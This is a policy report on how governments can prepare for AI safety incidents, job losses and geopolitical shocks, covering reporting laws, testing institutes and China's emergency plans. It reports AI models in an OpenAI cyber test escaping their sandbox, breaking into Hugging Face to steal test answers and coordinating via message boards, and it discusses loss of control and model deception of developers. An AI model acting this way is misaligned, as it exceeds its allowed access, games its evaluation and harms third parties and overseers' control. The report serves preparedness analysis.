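# National AI crisis plans: how governments can prepare for safety incidents, job losses and geopolitical shocks

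## What a national AI crisis plan is and why governments are urged to write one

A national AI crisis plan sets out in advance who will detect a national shock caused by artificial intelligence, who will decide how to respond, who will act and who will speak to the public. A shock here means a change too fast for ordinary policy to absorb. Writers on the subject mostly consider three kinds: safety incidents, such as an AI system that disables a power grid or that its operators cannot switch off; waves of job losses; and geopolitical ruptures, such as a foreign government cutting off access to AI models or to the chips that run them. Most proposals concern countries that use frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) without building them, and Canada comes up often.

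An AI incident is an event of any size in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, such as a coding assistant wiping a company's database. An AI emergency is an incident serious and urgent enough to need a government response beyond routine regulation. Mass layoffs are neither, because the AI is working as intended. But they can still amount to a shock, so a crisis plan has to cover more than an emergency plan does.

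Existing definitions of an emergency lean towards sudden events. The UK government's *The Amber Book* (2025), its handbook for running a crisis from the centre of government, defines an emergency as anything that causes or may cause serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Public Safety Canada's *An Emergency Management Framework for Canada* (2017) defines it as "a present or imminent event that requires prompt coordination of actions". The National People's Congress's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) limits the term to natural disasters, accidents, public health events and public security incidents that "occur abruptly". A blackout triggered by an AI system would probably qualify under all three definitions. A year of steadily rising unemployment would not meet the Chinese definition and would fit the Canadian one poorly.

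A crisis plan also differs from AI regulation, which tries to prevent harm. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants AI to be regulated like aviation. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposes mandatory testing and audits for frontier models, with the government blocking or reversing the release of any that fail. A crisis plan covers cases where those checks did not work, or where the dangerous model belongs to a company in another country. Rules that make developers report incidents fall between the two. The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, counts three jurisdictions with such rules (California, New York and the European Union), but objects that "reporting is not response" and that the United States has no federal plan for what happens once a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

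National AI strategies also differ from crisis plans, because they mostly promote growth. Canada, for example, launched a research strategy in 2017 and in 2024 budgeted $2.4 billion for AI, chiefly to give Canadian organisations computing power and speed up adoption (Tessari L'Allié, 2025). About $0.1 billion of that, or 4%, went to displaced workers and a new AI safety institute combined. This account comes from *Preparing for the AI Crisis*, by Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada), a nonpartisan not-for-profit that has pressed the federal government on AI since 2022.

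### How ordinary emergency planning works

Emergency planners begin by listing the hazards the country faces and naming a lead agency for each, which is the ministry or body that coordinates the response. The UK government publishes its list as *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*. The August 2023 version has separate columns for assessing a risk, for preparing and responding, and for recovery, because a different department can lead at each stage. In England, the environment department leads the response to a flood, and the department for housing and local government leads the recovery. The transport department leads on volcanic ash, and the Treasury leads on disruption to financial services.

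None of the first 44 entries is about AI. The nearest group covers disruption to critical sectors, with cyber attack and major software failure among the causes, and the lead department depends on which sector is affected. The Treasury would lead if a faulty AI system took down bank payments, and the science and technology department would lead if it took down the phone network. If both failed at once, there would be no obvious lead, and the Cabinet Office would advise the prime minister on whom to put in charge. Covid-19 exposed a similar weakness. *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office* (Markson, 2025) reports that the official inquiry into the pandemic called on the government to abolish the lead-department model for emergencies that hit the whole system at once.

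Work on each hazard then runs through four phases. The Chinese law has a chapter for each: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Canadian officials treat prevention and preparedness as separate components, have no separate one for monitoring, and note that the phases can overlap. The Chinese division is more useful for AI, where noticing the problem may be much of the difficulty. The table below compares a familiar hazard with two of the AI shocks and gives example measures for each phase.

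| Phase | A flood | An AI safety incident | Sudden job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Dykes, building codes, evacuation plans | Backup systems, agreements with AI developers, rehearsals | A benefits system that can take on many new claimants |
| Monitoring and warning | Weather forecasts, river gauges | Tests of new models, incident reports from companies | Layoff notices, benefit claims |
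| Response | Evacuation, rescue, public alerts | Isolating or shutting down the system, public alerts | Emergency income support |
| Recovery | Rebuilding, financial assistance | Restoring services, finding the cause | Retraining, changes to the tax base |

It is debatable whether AI needs its own crisis plan, because some governments already have plans meant for any emergency. Canada takes an all-hazards approach, in which governments build the parts common to every emergency once and add hazard-specific parts only where a gap remains. According to Public Safety Canada, one advantage of this approach is that it also helps with hazards nobody has foreseen. Britain's Amber Book also applies to every type of crisis, so ministers could already use it unchanged to manage an AI emergency.

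Governments would still lack engineers who can tell whether a model is misbehaving, a working line to the company that runs it, and legal authority to order it shut down. For safety incidents, an AI crisis plan can therefore be a short annex to existing emergency arrangements. Those arrangements suit job losses much less well, because job losses unfold at a different speed.

### Three shocks at different speeds

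British planners distinguish rapid-onset crises, which come with little or no notice, from rising-tide crises, which give a lead time of days, weeks or even months. A cyber attack on the health service is one of their examples of a rapid-onset crisis, while an epidemic breaking out in another country is a rising-tide crisis. Most AI safety incidents would be rapid-onset events, with hours or days between the first sign and serious harm. Some might become what the UK government calls rolling crises, which come in bursts, if engineers patched a faulty system and it failed again a week later.

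Job losses would take months or years. That is slow even for a "rising tide" crisis, and it looks more like what the handbook calls the enduring phase, when the situation has stabilised but keeps eroding the economy or people's way of life. Governments usually respond to that phase by changing policy, without activating their emergency response. But if unemployment doubled in a year, a normal budget cycle would be too slow to deal with it, even though the rise would be too gradual for an emergency response. No one in the system is clearly responsible for problems that develop at that speed.

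A geopolitical rupture can happen suddenly, as when an export ban takes effect overnight, or develop over years through rivalry over who builds the most powerful AI systems. Tessari L'Allié expects that rivalry to put states under "enormous pressure" to obstruct their rivals before those rivals succeed.

The shocks can trigger one another. In Tessari L'Allié's example, layoffs cut income tax revenue just as more people need assistance, some of the unemployed default on their mortgages, consumer spending shifts, and the damage spreads to banks. If people conclude that nothing will replace their jobs, he expects unrest, possibly severe enough that AI developers would need protection.

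A crisis can also start abroad. Suppose a frontier model causes a serious accident in the United States, and the US government responds by suspending foreign access to it. A Canadian insurer that replaced its claims staff with the model a year earlier would lose the service that day and no longer have the people who used to do the work. Although the accident itself did no harm in Canada, the country would face a diplomatic dispute and a failure of essential services with the same cause. Under a system that assigns each hazard to one agency, two different ministries would handle them.

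### The AIGS Canada white paper

The AIGS Canada white paper of October 2025, a six-page document for federal political leaders, makes the clearest case for a plan. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tessari L'Allié defines as the first systems that can match or outcompete human beings in the real world. He thinks leading laboratories could build it in one to three years. His chart of the crisis puts AGI at 2027 and much more capable "superintelligence" at 2029, each with a question mark.

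Those dates are based partly on the trend in AI capabilities and partly on what the companies say is possible, and companies raising money have reasons to be optimistic. Tessari L'Allié concedes that they could be wrong. He names two unknowns: how many technical breakthroughs are still missing and whether the exponential pace of progress will hold. The time governments have left depends on both.

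He describes the coming crisis as having five elements: major accidents and attacks, geopolitical conflict, job displacement, economic and fiscal shocks, and public unrest. The first includes terrorists using AI systems as weapons and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. He considers job disruption across the whole economy unavoidable but leaves open how quickly it will happen. The economic and fiscal shocks and the unrest largely result from the other three elements.

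The white paper ends with four recommendations, all for completion by the third quarter of 2026:

1. *Pivot to meet the crisis.* Set up a permanent task force on AGI with the prime minister in the chair and key ministers, opposition leaders and provincial premiers as members, and reconsider the priority of any government project that AGI is likely to upend.
2. *Spearhead the global response.* Start international talks and host a summit by early 2026. The agenda would include a global pause in development and, as an alternative, a single shared international laboratory.
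3. *Build resilience at home.* Secure domestic compute (the chips and data centres on which AI models are trained and run), diversify supply chains, prepare for the loss of income tax, strengthen critical infrastructure and defence, and require labels on AI-generated content.
4. *Engage Canadians in a national conversation.* Consult the public across the country on the main decisions about AGI, and use the results in domestic and foreign policy.

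That deadline has passed, and a second one is close. When AIGS Canada (2025) released the paper, it warned that governments might have less than 18 months before laboratories developed smarter-than-human AI. Those 18 months end in April 2027.

The white paper is better read as a case for having a plan, with a list of things to build first, than as an operational plan. It contains no triggers, meaning conditions agreed in advance that start a specified response, and names no lead agency for any of the five elements. It also doesn't describe what the task force would do on the first day of an emergency. This is partly because Tessari L'Allié thinks only a global agreement could protect Canadians from the main danger. He sees resilience at home as a way to deal with the secondary effects, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure or the loss of foreign compute.

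### The argument and its premises

The case for planning now, in this paper and in others like it, rests on three premises:

1. Large AI shocks are plausible within the next few years.
2. The institutions that could handle them take years to build.
3. Some responses are useless if officials have to improvise them.

If all three hold, a government that waits for the first shock will have waited too long.

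Premise 2, that governments act slowly, has good support. Amodei says that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in a data centre. He judges that the policy moves of early 2026 were at least a year behind the technology. Amodei runs one of the companies setting that pace, but it is easy to find other evidence of slow government. The British government revised its crisis handbook in 2013 and not again until 2025. Canada's proposed AI and Data Act, part of a 2022 bill, never passed.

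Governments make decisions faster when they are frightened, as they did in 2020. Tessari L'Allié cites Covid-19 as an example of leaders rightly dropping other business. But even in an emergency, training staff and testing systems takes longer than making decisions.

A better objection is that governments can prepare elaborately for an emergency that never comes. Amodei himself describes a similar problem with AI laws in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take, so early laws were likely to impose pointless duties and miss the real dangers. The all-hazards approach partly addresses this objection, because a reserve of technical staff or a clear chain of command keeps most of its value if the forecast turns out wrong, unlike a detailed script for one imagined disaster.

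Premise 3 is strong for some shocks and weak for others. Public Safety Canada's examples of preparedness include mutual assistance agreements, inventories of resources, training and exercises, none of which can usefully start in the middle of a fast-moving incident. Legal powers also have to be in place beforehand, because a government that finds no statute lets it order a data centre offline will not get one the same day. Job losses allow more time, since a parliament would have months to debate benefit levels. But the government would need a payment system that could reach a million new claimants sooner than that, so some of the work still has to be done in advance.

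### How soon large shocks might come

Premise 1 is the most disputed, and opinion on it has been shifting in late 2026. Early in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

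The argument draws on mathematics, where AI went in about three years from failing at four-digit addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is best at, because a laboratory can test whether a new method trains a better model. Automated researchers would then speed up the next round of progress. This has partly begun. Patel cites the evaluation organisation METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and found that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's own use of AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

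Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, goes further than Patel. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano estimates a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI systems working with a fixed stock of chips and data will soon be able to keep improving themselves through many rounds before the gains run out. In the discussion that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of such sustained self-improvement above 50 per cent.

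Several economists and technology writers share Erdil's doubts. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises their case. Ramez Naam argues that AI still automates only short stretches of the research process, and Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of progress has required more resources than the last.

Ten to twenty per cent within three years is still high by the standards of emergency planning. The British list, for example, has lead departments for dam failures and severe space weather. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their estimates was not huge and that society needs a sensible plan either way.

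Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. For instance, AI may well find new drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This result bears directly on Patel's analogy with mathematics. A better model could overturn the result, and they plan to repeat the test regularly. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

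They still support preparation. They call resilience the most neglected part of society's defences against AI risk and want it to become central, partly because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available whatever regulators do.

The disagreement therefore affects the order of work more than whether to begin. If Patel is right, job losses and loss of control could arrive close together before 2030, and any measure that takes five years to build is already late. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, governments have longer to prepare for layoffs because employers reorganise slowly, but an attacker with a capable model does not have to wait for them. Amodei dates the change in cybersecurity to the first half of 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed, without an intelligence explosion, that frontier models could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. On either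 view, governments have the least time to prepare for safety incidents.

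## How a government would learn of a dangerous AI incident

A warning about a dangerous AI incident goes through several steps before a minister can act on it. First, someone notices the problem, usually a developer running tests or a company that the system has harmed. The developer then works out whether the law requires it to tell the authorities. An agency receives the notice, experts judge how serious the incident is, and an official takes their judgement to whoever can order a response. A warning can stall at any of these steps, and one stalled at the first step in July 2026.

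### The Hugging Face breach

That month OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI's researchers had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online. Apparently without being told to, they then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test.

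Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The AI agent ran tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, saying an AI agent was responsible, but did not know which model the agent used. On 21 July, OpenAI said the model was its own. The public broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face had shut down the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

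So the developer's monitoring was slower than the victim's, even though reporting laws rely on developers to give the first warning. There may also have been earlier signs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI's agents ran a months-long breakout before the hack, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI did. It is hard to tell from the timing whether those two companies had only just noticed the breakouts or had known for a while.

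Developers' tests can also give a prompt warning. Within weeks of the breach, OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, had crossed the company's critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI later published results from tests of Astra's safeguards, in which people tried to trick the model into helping with attacks. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Governments learned all of this because OpenAI chose to publish it.

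### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) is the main American reporting law in force. It requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours only if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must send that report to an appropriate authority, such as the police, which may not be Cal OES. The first official to learn of a life-threatening incident could therefore be a county sheriff, and the law does not require the sheriff to pass the report on.

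New York's RAISE Act is stricter but not yet in force. An amendment signed in March 2026 set its starting date at 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger makes it harder to gain time by delaying a formal finding. When lives are at imminent risk, the developer must also alert the police or a safety agency within 24 hours.

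The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the kind of harm.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, backed by the AI Act |
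| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Same threshold | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models |
| Main deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate 24-hour rule |
| Who receives the report | Cal OES; police or another suitable authority in 24-hour cases | New office in the Department of Financial Services; police or a safety agency in 24-hour cases | European AI Office |

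Illinois has enacted a similar law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

It is hard to tell which companies the California law covers because the threshold depends on the computing power used in training, which companies do not have to publish. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI. Only OpenAI was publicly known to be a "large" one, meaning that it also had more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but only large ones face a penalty for failing to. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for any company that could face it. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

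Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). The allegation is not a finding by the state. The state laws may also not last, because a discussion draft in Congress would override state rules on AI model development for three years (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026).

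### Why the July breach did not have to be reported

The California law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises. The law defines this as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
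3. Developers lose control of a model and someone dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois use the same categories. Three of them require actual harm on a scale that the July breach did not reach, so only the deception category could have applied. Arnold and Llerena, who write for the legal research institute LawAI, conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report under that category either. The models got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it is unclear whether they tried to hide what they were doing. The breach also happened during a test, although the test was designed to measure hacking skill and no attack on a real company was planned. The hardest requirement to meet is a higher catastrophic risk,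 because the incident caused little financial damage and no injuries, far short of 50 deaths.

California agreed that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, told Pho that the governor should have signed his broader 2024 bill instead of vetoing it. By August, OpenAI was asking California to toughen the law.

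This is a serious defect for a crisis plan, because a government would hear about 50 deaths without a legal notice. It would get a more useful warning from an earlier escape that hurt no one, but under these laws the developer can keep that to itself. Arnold and Llerena also point out that the requirement is circular, since a developer has to establish that a model was deceptive, or that the risk had risen, before it owes a report, when the point of reporting is to find out such things.

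Even a compulsory report would contain little. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the company was using the model internally. An official reading such a report on the July breach would not have learned how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the models had received, how long OpenAI took to notice, or whether any of the harm was still going on, which would determine whether a minister needed to be told immediately.

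Arnold and Llerena want developers to report anything that would change the government's understanding of the risk, including unexpected behaviour in unreleased models. An agency could then receive more reports than it can read. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short first notice for urgent cases, with details to follow, and periodic summaries for the rest. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out the California law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat how to sort incident information as one of the main choices the state still has to make. They too think California needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

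A government could also learn of an incident from a developer's staff or the public. The law bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who handle safety risks for reporting a substantial danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. Members of the public can file incident reports through the same Cal OES web portal that developers use, but Cal OES has to review only the developers' reports. If Hugging Face had used the portal in July, Cal OES might not have read its report.

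### The national security case proposal

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) defines an incident differently and proposes a legal regime in three phases. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models.

In the first phase, a developer writes a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model poses no unacceptable threat to national security. The main claim might be that the model does not create an unacceptable cyber threat. More specific claims would support it, for instance that the model cannot help particular kinds of attackers carry out particular kinds of attack. An incident is any event that weakens one of these claims. If a security researcher showed that an amateur could use the model to break into a water utility's control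 system, the developer would have to report the finding, even if no one had attacked a real utility.

The second phase begins when the developer discovers an incident. The developer must notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. The agency coordinates emergency containment if necessary.

In the third phase, the agency investigates. It could query the model extensively, examine some of its internal workings, and demand documents and test results. Once it found the cause, it could order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness, including companies that had no incident.

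Ortega bases this regime on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where organisations report near misses as well as accidents. In aviation, one federal body investigates crashes and another changes the rules afterwards. The proposed AI agency would do both jobs.

The definition solves the circularity that Arnold and Llerena criticize, because a developer would not have to prove deception or estimate the chance of a catastrophe. It would only have to notice that a claim it had made to the government was no longer true. The weakness is that the developer writes those claims, and has an incentive to keep them few and vague because a vague case is hard to contradict. Arnold and Llerena warn of the same incentive in laws that tie reporting to risk assessments without specifying what an assessment must contain. Ortega's agency would need the power to reject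 a poor case before release.

The proposal covers only models that the public can use, so it would probably also have missed the July breach. Ortega accepts that companies could in principle write such cases for internal use too. In that version, a claim that the sandbox kept the models offline would have failed as soon as one reached the internet. The 24 hours would still have started only when OpenAI found out, days after Hugging Face did.

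### Working out what a report means

A report is only useful if the agency that receives it can understand it. Cal OES put its AI portal on the page of its cybersecurity centre, which is suited to hacking incidents but poorly suited to reports about a model that helps people make pathogens. The law gives the office no power to question the developer or examine the model. The office may forward reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government, but does not have to. From January 2027 it must publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed, which will be too late and too general to serve as a warning.

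Investigators may also lack tools. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* reports that when Hugging Face tried to trace the July attack with American AI models, the models' safety guardrails blocked the work. The company turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. A government lab could run into the same refusals during an emergency. Arranging an exemption with the developers beforehand would be easier and faster than negotiating one then.

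A case from November 2026 went much better. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The results came from one of its internal models, and one paper contained a new attack. Governments and banks are moving their systems to this kind of encryption, so officials urgently needed to know whether the new standards were still safe.

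A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, assessed the results almost at once. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* is dated the same month as the results, so its members had probably seen them before publication. The panel found that the attack does not break either of the two American standards built on lattices, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It expected the attack to improve and advised everyone to continue moving to the new encryption. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

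That is about as fast as expert assessment can go, and several things made it possible. Anthropic wanted the results checked. A computer could verify the proofs, so the reviewers could focus on what the results meant. And the panel gave officials a usable answer, to keep going. A breach like the one in July has none of these advantages, because the evidence is in the logs of a company that may be facing lawsuits. Public review also covers only what is public. In the same week, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that there were separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use, according to The Record's December report *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. A minister without access to those discoveries could have read the panel's assessment and felt safer than was justified.

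The last handover, from the experts to the minister, can fail even when the assessment is good. Technical staff may hesitate to disturb a minister over something they are 60 per cent sure of, unless the government has agreed which severity levels warrant a call.

### Government testing as early warning

Governments can also test models themselves and find a dangerous ability before anyone has used it. The UK AI Security Institute does this with "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model tries to carry out a complete attack without help.

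The institute's test results have changed quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of the institute's full attack simulations, which it took as a sign that the gains extended beyond one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

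On 1 December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models took over a hardened company network in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models did original security research to find a way in, since the testers had not planted one. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July breach, had never taken over the network.

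These tests overstate the danger in some respects. The institute (AISI) had turned off the models' safeguards, no one was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. AISI also acknowledges in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its ranges lack the defensive tools of a well-protected real network and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms. So the December result does not prove that the models could take over a well-defended bank.

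Testing gives a government an independent check on the developer's claims, which no incident report can. OpenAI had rated the cyber risk from both models as critical, and the institute concluded that its own results supported that rating. Testing can also give a government time to prepare. In 2025 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and no government can recall, were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in the institute's internal tests, and the gap has since narrowed. The institute cautions that open models may not repeat the most recent jumps. Still, a minister who read the December result would be wise to assume that network operators have only months to strengthen their defences.

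The United States has a more formal route to early access. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the federal government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly states that it does not create a licensing requirement, but in practice the arrangement has been harder to refuse than this suggests. Within the month, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks. *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis published by Lawfare in October, treats the arrangement as licensing in all but name.

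Thirty days is enough time to run a cyber range and perhaps to warn the operators of power grids. But the window opens shortly before release, when a company may already have been using the model internally for months. The July breach happened during an internal test of an unreleased model, which a government relying on the 30-day window might not have known existed. California's law does somewhat better because it requires large developers to send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Outsiders cannot judge how well the federal framework works because, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information.

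### What a country without its own developers would learn

Almost none of this reaches a country that has neither a frontier developer nor a testing institute. Foreign governments are not on California's list of bodies that may receive an incident report, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Such a country would depend on Californian officials to forward the report to the US government, and on the US government to pass the news on through whatever intelligence or diplomatic ties the two countries have.

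A government that isn't notified directly would learn of an incident from the news. In July, it would have learned on the 16th that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, and on the 21st whose agent it was. Reuters didn't report until the 28th, citing an executive, that the agent had also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal Labs. The public AI Incident Database lists the story. If the Modal Labs customer had been a hospital in a third country, that country's government could have gone 12 days without knowing that the attack concerned it. In August, OpenAI staff revealed at a security conference in Las Vegas that the models had coordinated with one another through message boards.

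Governments can learn of slower dangers more easily. The British institute publishes many of its test results, and any government could read the cryptographers' assessment as soon as it came out. A small team that follows these publications and can explain them to ministers may be enough for a shock that builds over months.

A country needs its own sources to learn of a fast-moving incident in time. The victim was the first to notice the July breach, which suggests that potential victims are one such source. A government can require its hospitals, banks and power companies to report serious cyber intrusions within hours, whatever the cause, even if it has no frontier developer on its territory. It can also make prompt notice of incidents a condition of public contracts for access to foreign models.

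Agreements with better-informed governments would help too. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act, which allows European authorities to share confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. They have the United States in mind, but the provision could be more useful to a country that gets no reports.

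## Who declares an AI emergency and who takes charge

When a warning reaches the top of government, someone has to decide whether it is an emergency. The government can activate a crisis plan, which brings the right officials together and puts one of them in charge, usually without any legal formality. It can also declare a legal emergency, which gives it powers it does not normally have, such as the power to close businesses or seize property. Most AI incidents would probably need only a crisis plan.

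China has published the most complete arrangements for AI emergencies. In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a new National Emergency Response Plan to replace one from 2005. Seven months later, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a guide to handling incidents in generative AI services.

### China's chain of command

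The plan is known abroad for its long list of hazards that officials must monitor, which ends with "AI security", after earthquakes and infectious disease. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. But the list also includes plant pests, food safety and unusual financial movements (full text in Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*), so the inclusion of AI is weak evidence of how large an AI disaster the drafters had in mind.

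AI is also missing from the part of the plan that defines emergencies. It lists the same four types of emergency as the Emergency Response Law. Cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents count as accidents.

In China, the lead agency depends on the type of incident. The central cyberspace office, which also regulates AI services as the Cyberspace Administration of China, coordinates responses to cyber, data and information incidents. The National Health Commission handles health emergencies, and the Ministry of Public Security handles major public security incidents. No agency is explicitly assigned AI incidents. The cyberspace office would lead if a chatbot leaked personal data, and the health commission would lead if a model helped someone start an epidemic. The cyberspace office would probably also lead the response to a loss of control over an AI system, but the plan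 does not specify which agency would.

The severity of an event determines who commands the response. Officials make a quick initial assessment and grade the event as especially major, major, relatively major or general. Provincial leaders normally command the response to the top two grades, city leaders the third and county leaders the fourth. A national headquarters can take over if necessary, and the central leadership can approve a new one for the event.

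This default works for a flood, which happens in a particular place, but no single province is the obvious one to handle a faulty model used all over the country. When an event crosses boundaries, the regions involved respond jointly or the next level of government takes command, so the central government in Beijing would probably take charge of a serious AI incident almost at once.

Two other rules suit AI better because they let a government act on what an incident could become. Officials must immediately report any event that could grow into one of the top two grades, however minor it looks. They must also raise the response level decisively for events that are unlikely but very dangerous.

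### How an AI incident is graded

The TC260 guide is more specific about AI. It sorts incidents into ten categories, based on GB/T 20986-2023, a national standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI, describes the three main ones. Content incidents involve harmful or illegal output, such as hacking techniques. Data incidents include leaks and "poisoning", in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. Cyberattacks include tampering with a model and flooding a service with traffic until it fails.

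A response team then grades the incident by the importance of the services or data affected, the business losses and the harm to society. Level 1, the most serious, includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Level 2 includes mass leaks of sensitive personal data. Level 3 covers significant incidents, and Level 4 covers general ones.

Suppose a bank's chatbot starts showing customers one another's account records. If it exposed a dozen records before the bank noticed, the incident would probably be Level 4, but the same technical fault could expose ten million records, which would match the Level 2 example.

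The grade affects how the company reports the incident and which of its prepared plans it activates. Companies are supposed to report incidents at Level 3 and above immediately and file routine reports for lesser ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025). They are also supposed to prepare measures for each category and level, set up an incident response team and hold drills.

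The guide divides this work into four phases: preparation, monitoring and early warning, response, and review and improvement. The first three resemble phases in the Emergency Response Law. The fourth replaces the law's "recovery and reconstruction", probably because the guide is mainly for companies, which need to restore a service and correct their procedures.

A company's Level 1 report would alert the regulator, but the grade does not put the country into an emergency. Officials would still have to decide whether to activate a government response. Under the national plan, the State Council or a department it chooses sets the standards for grading national emergencies.

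### Which parts are binding

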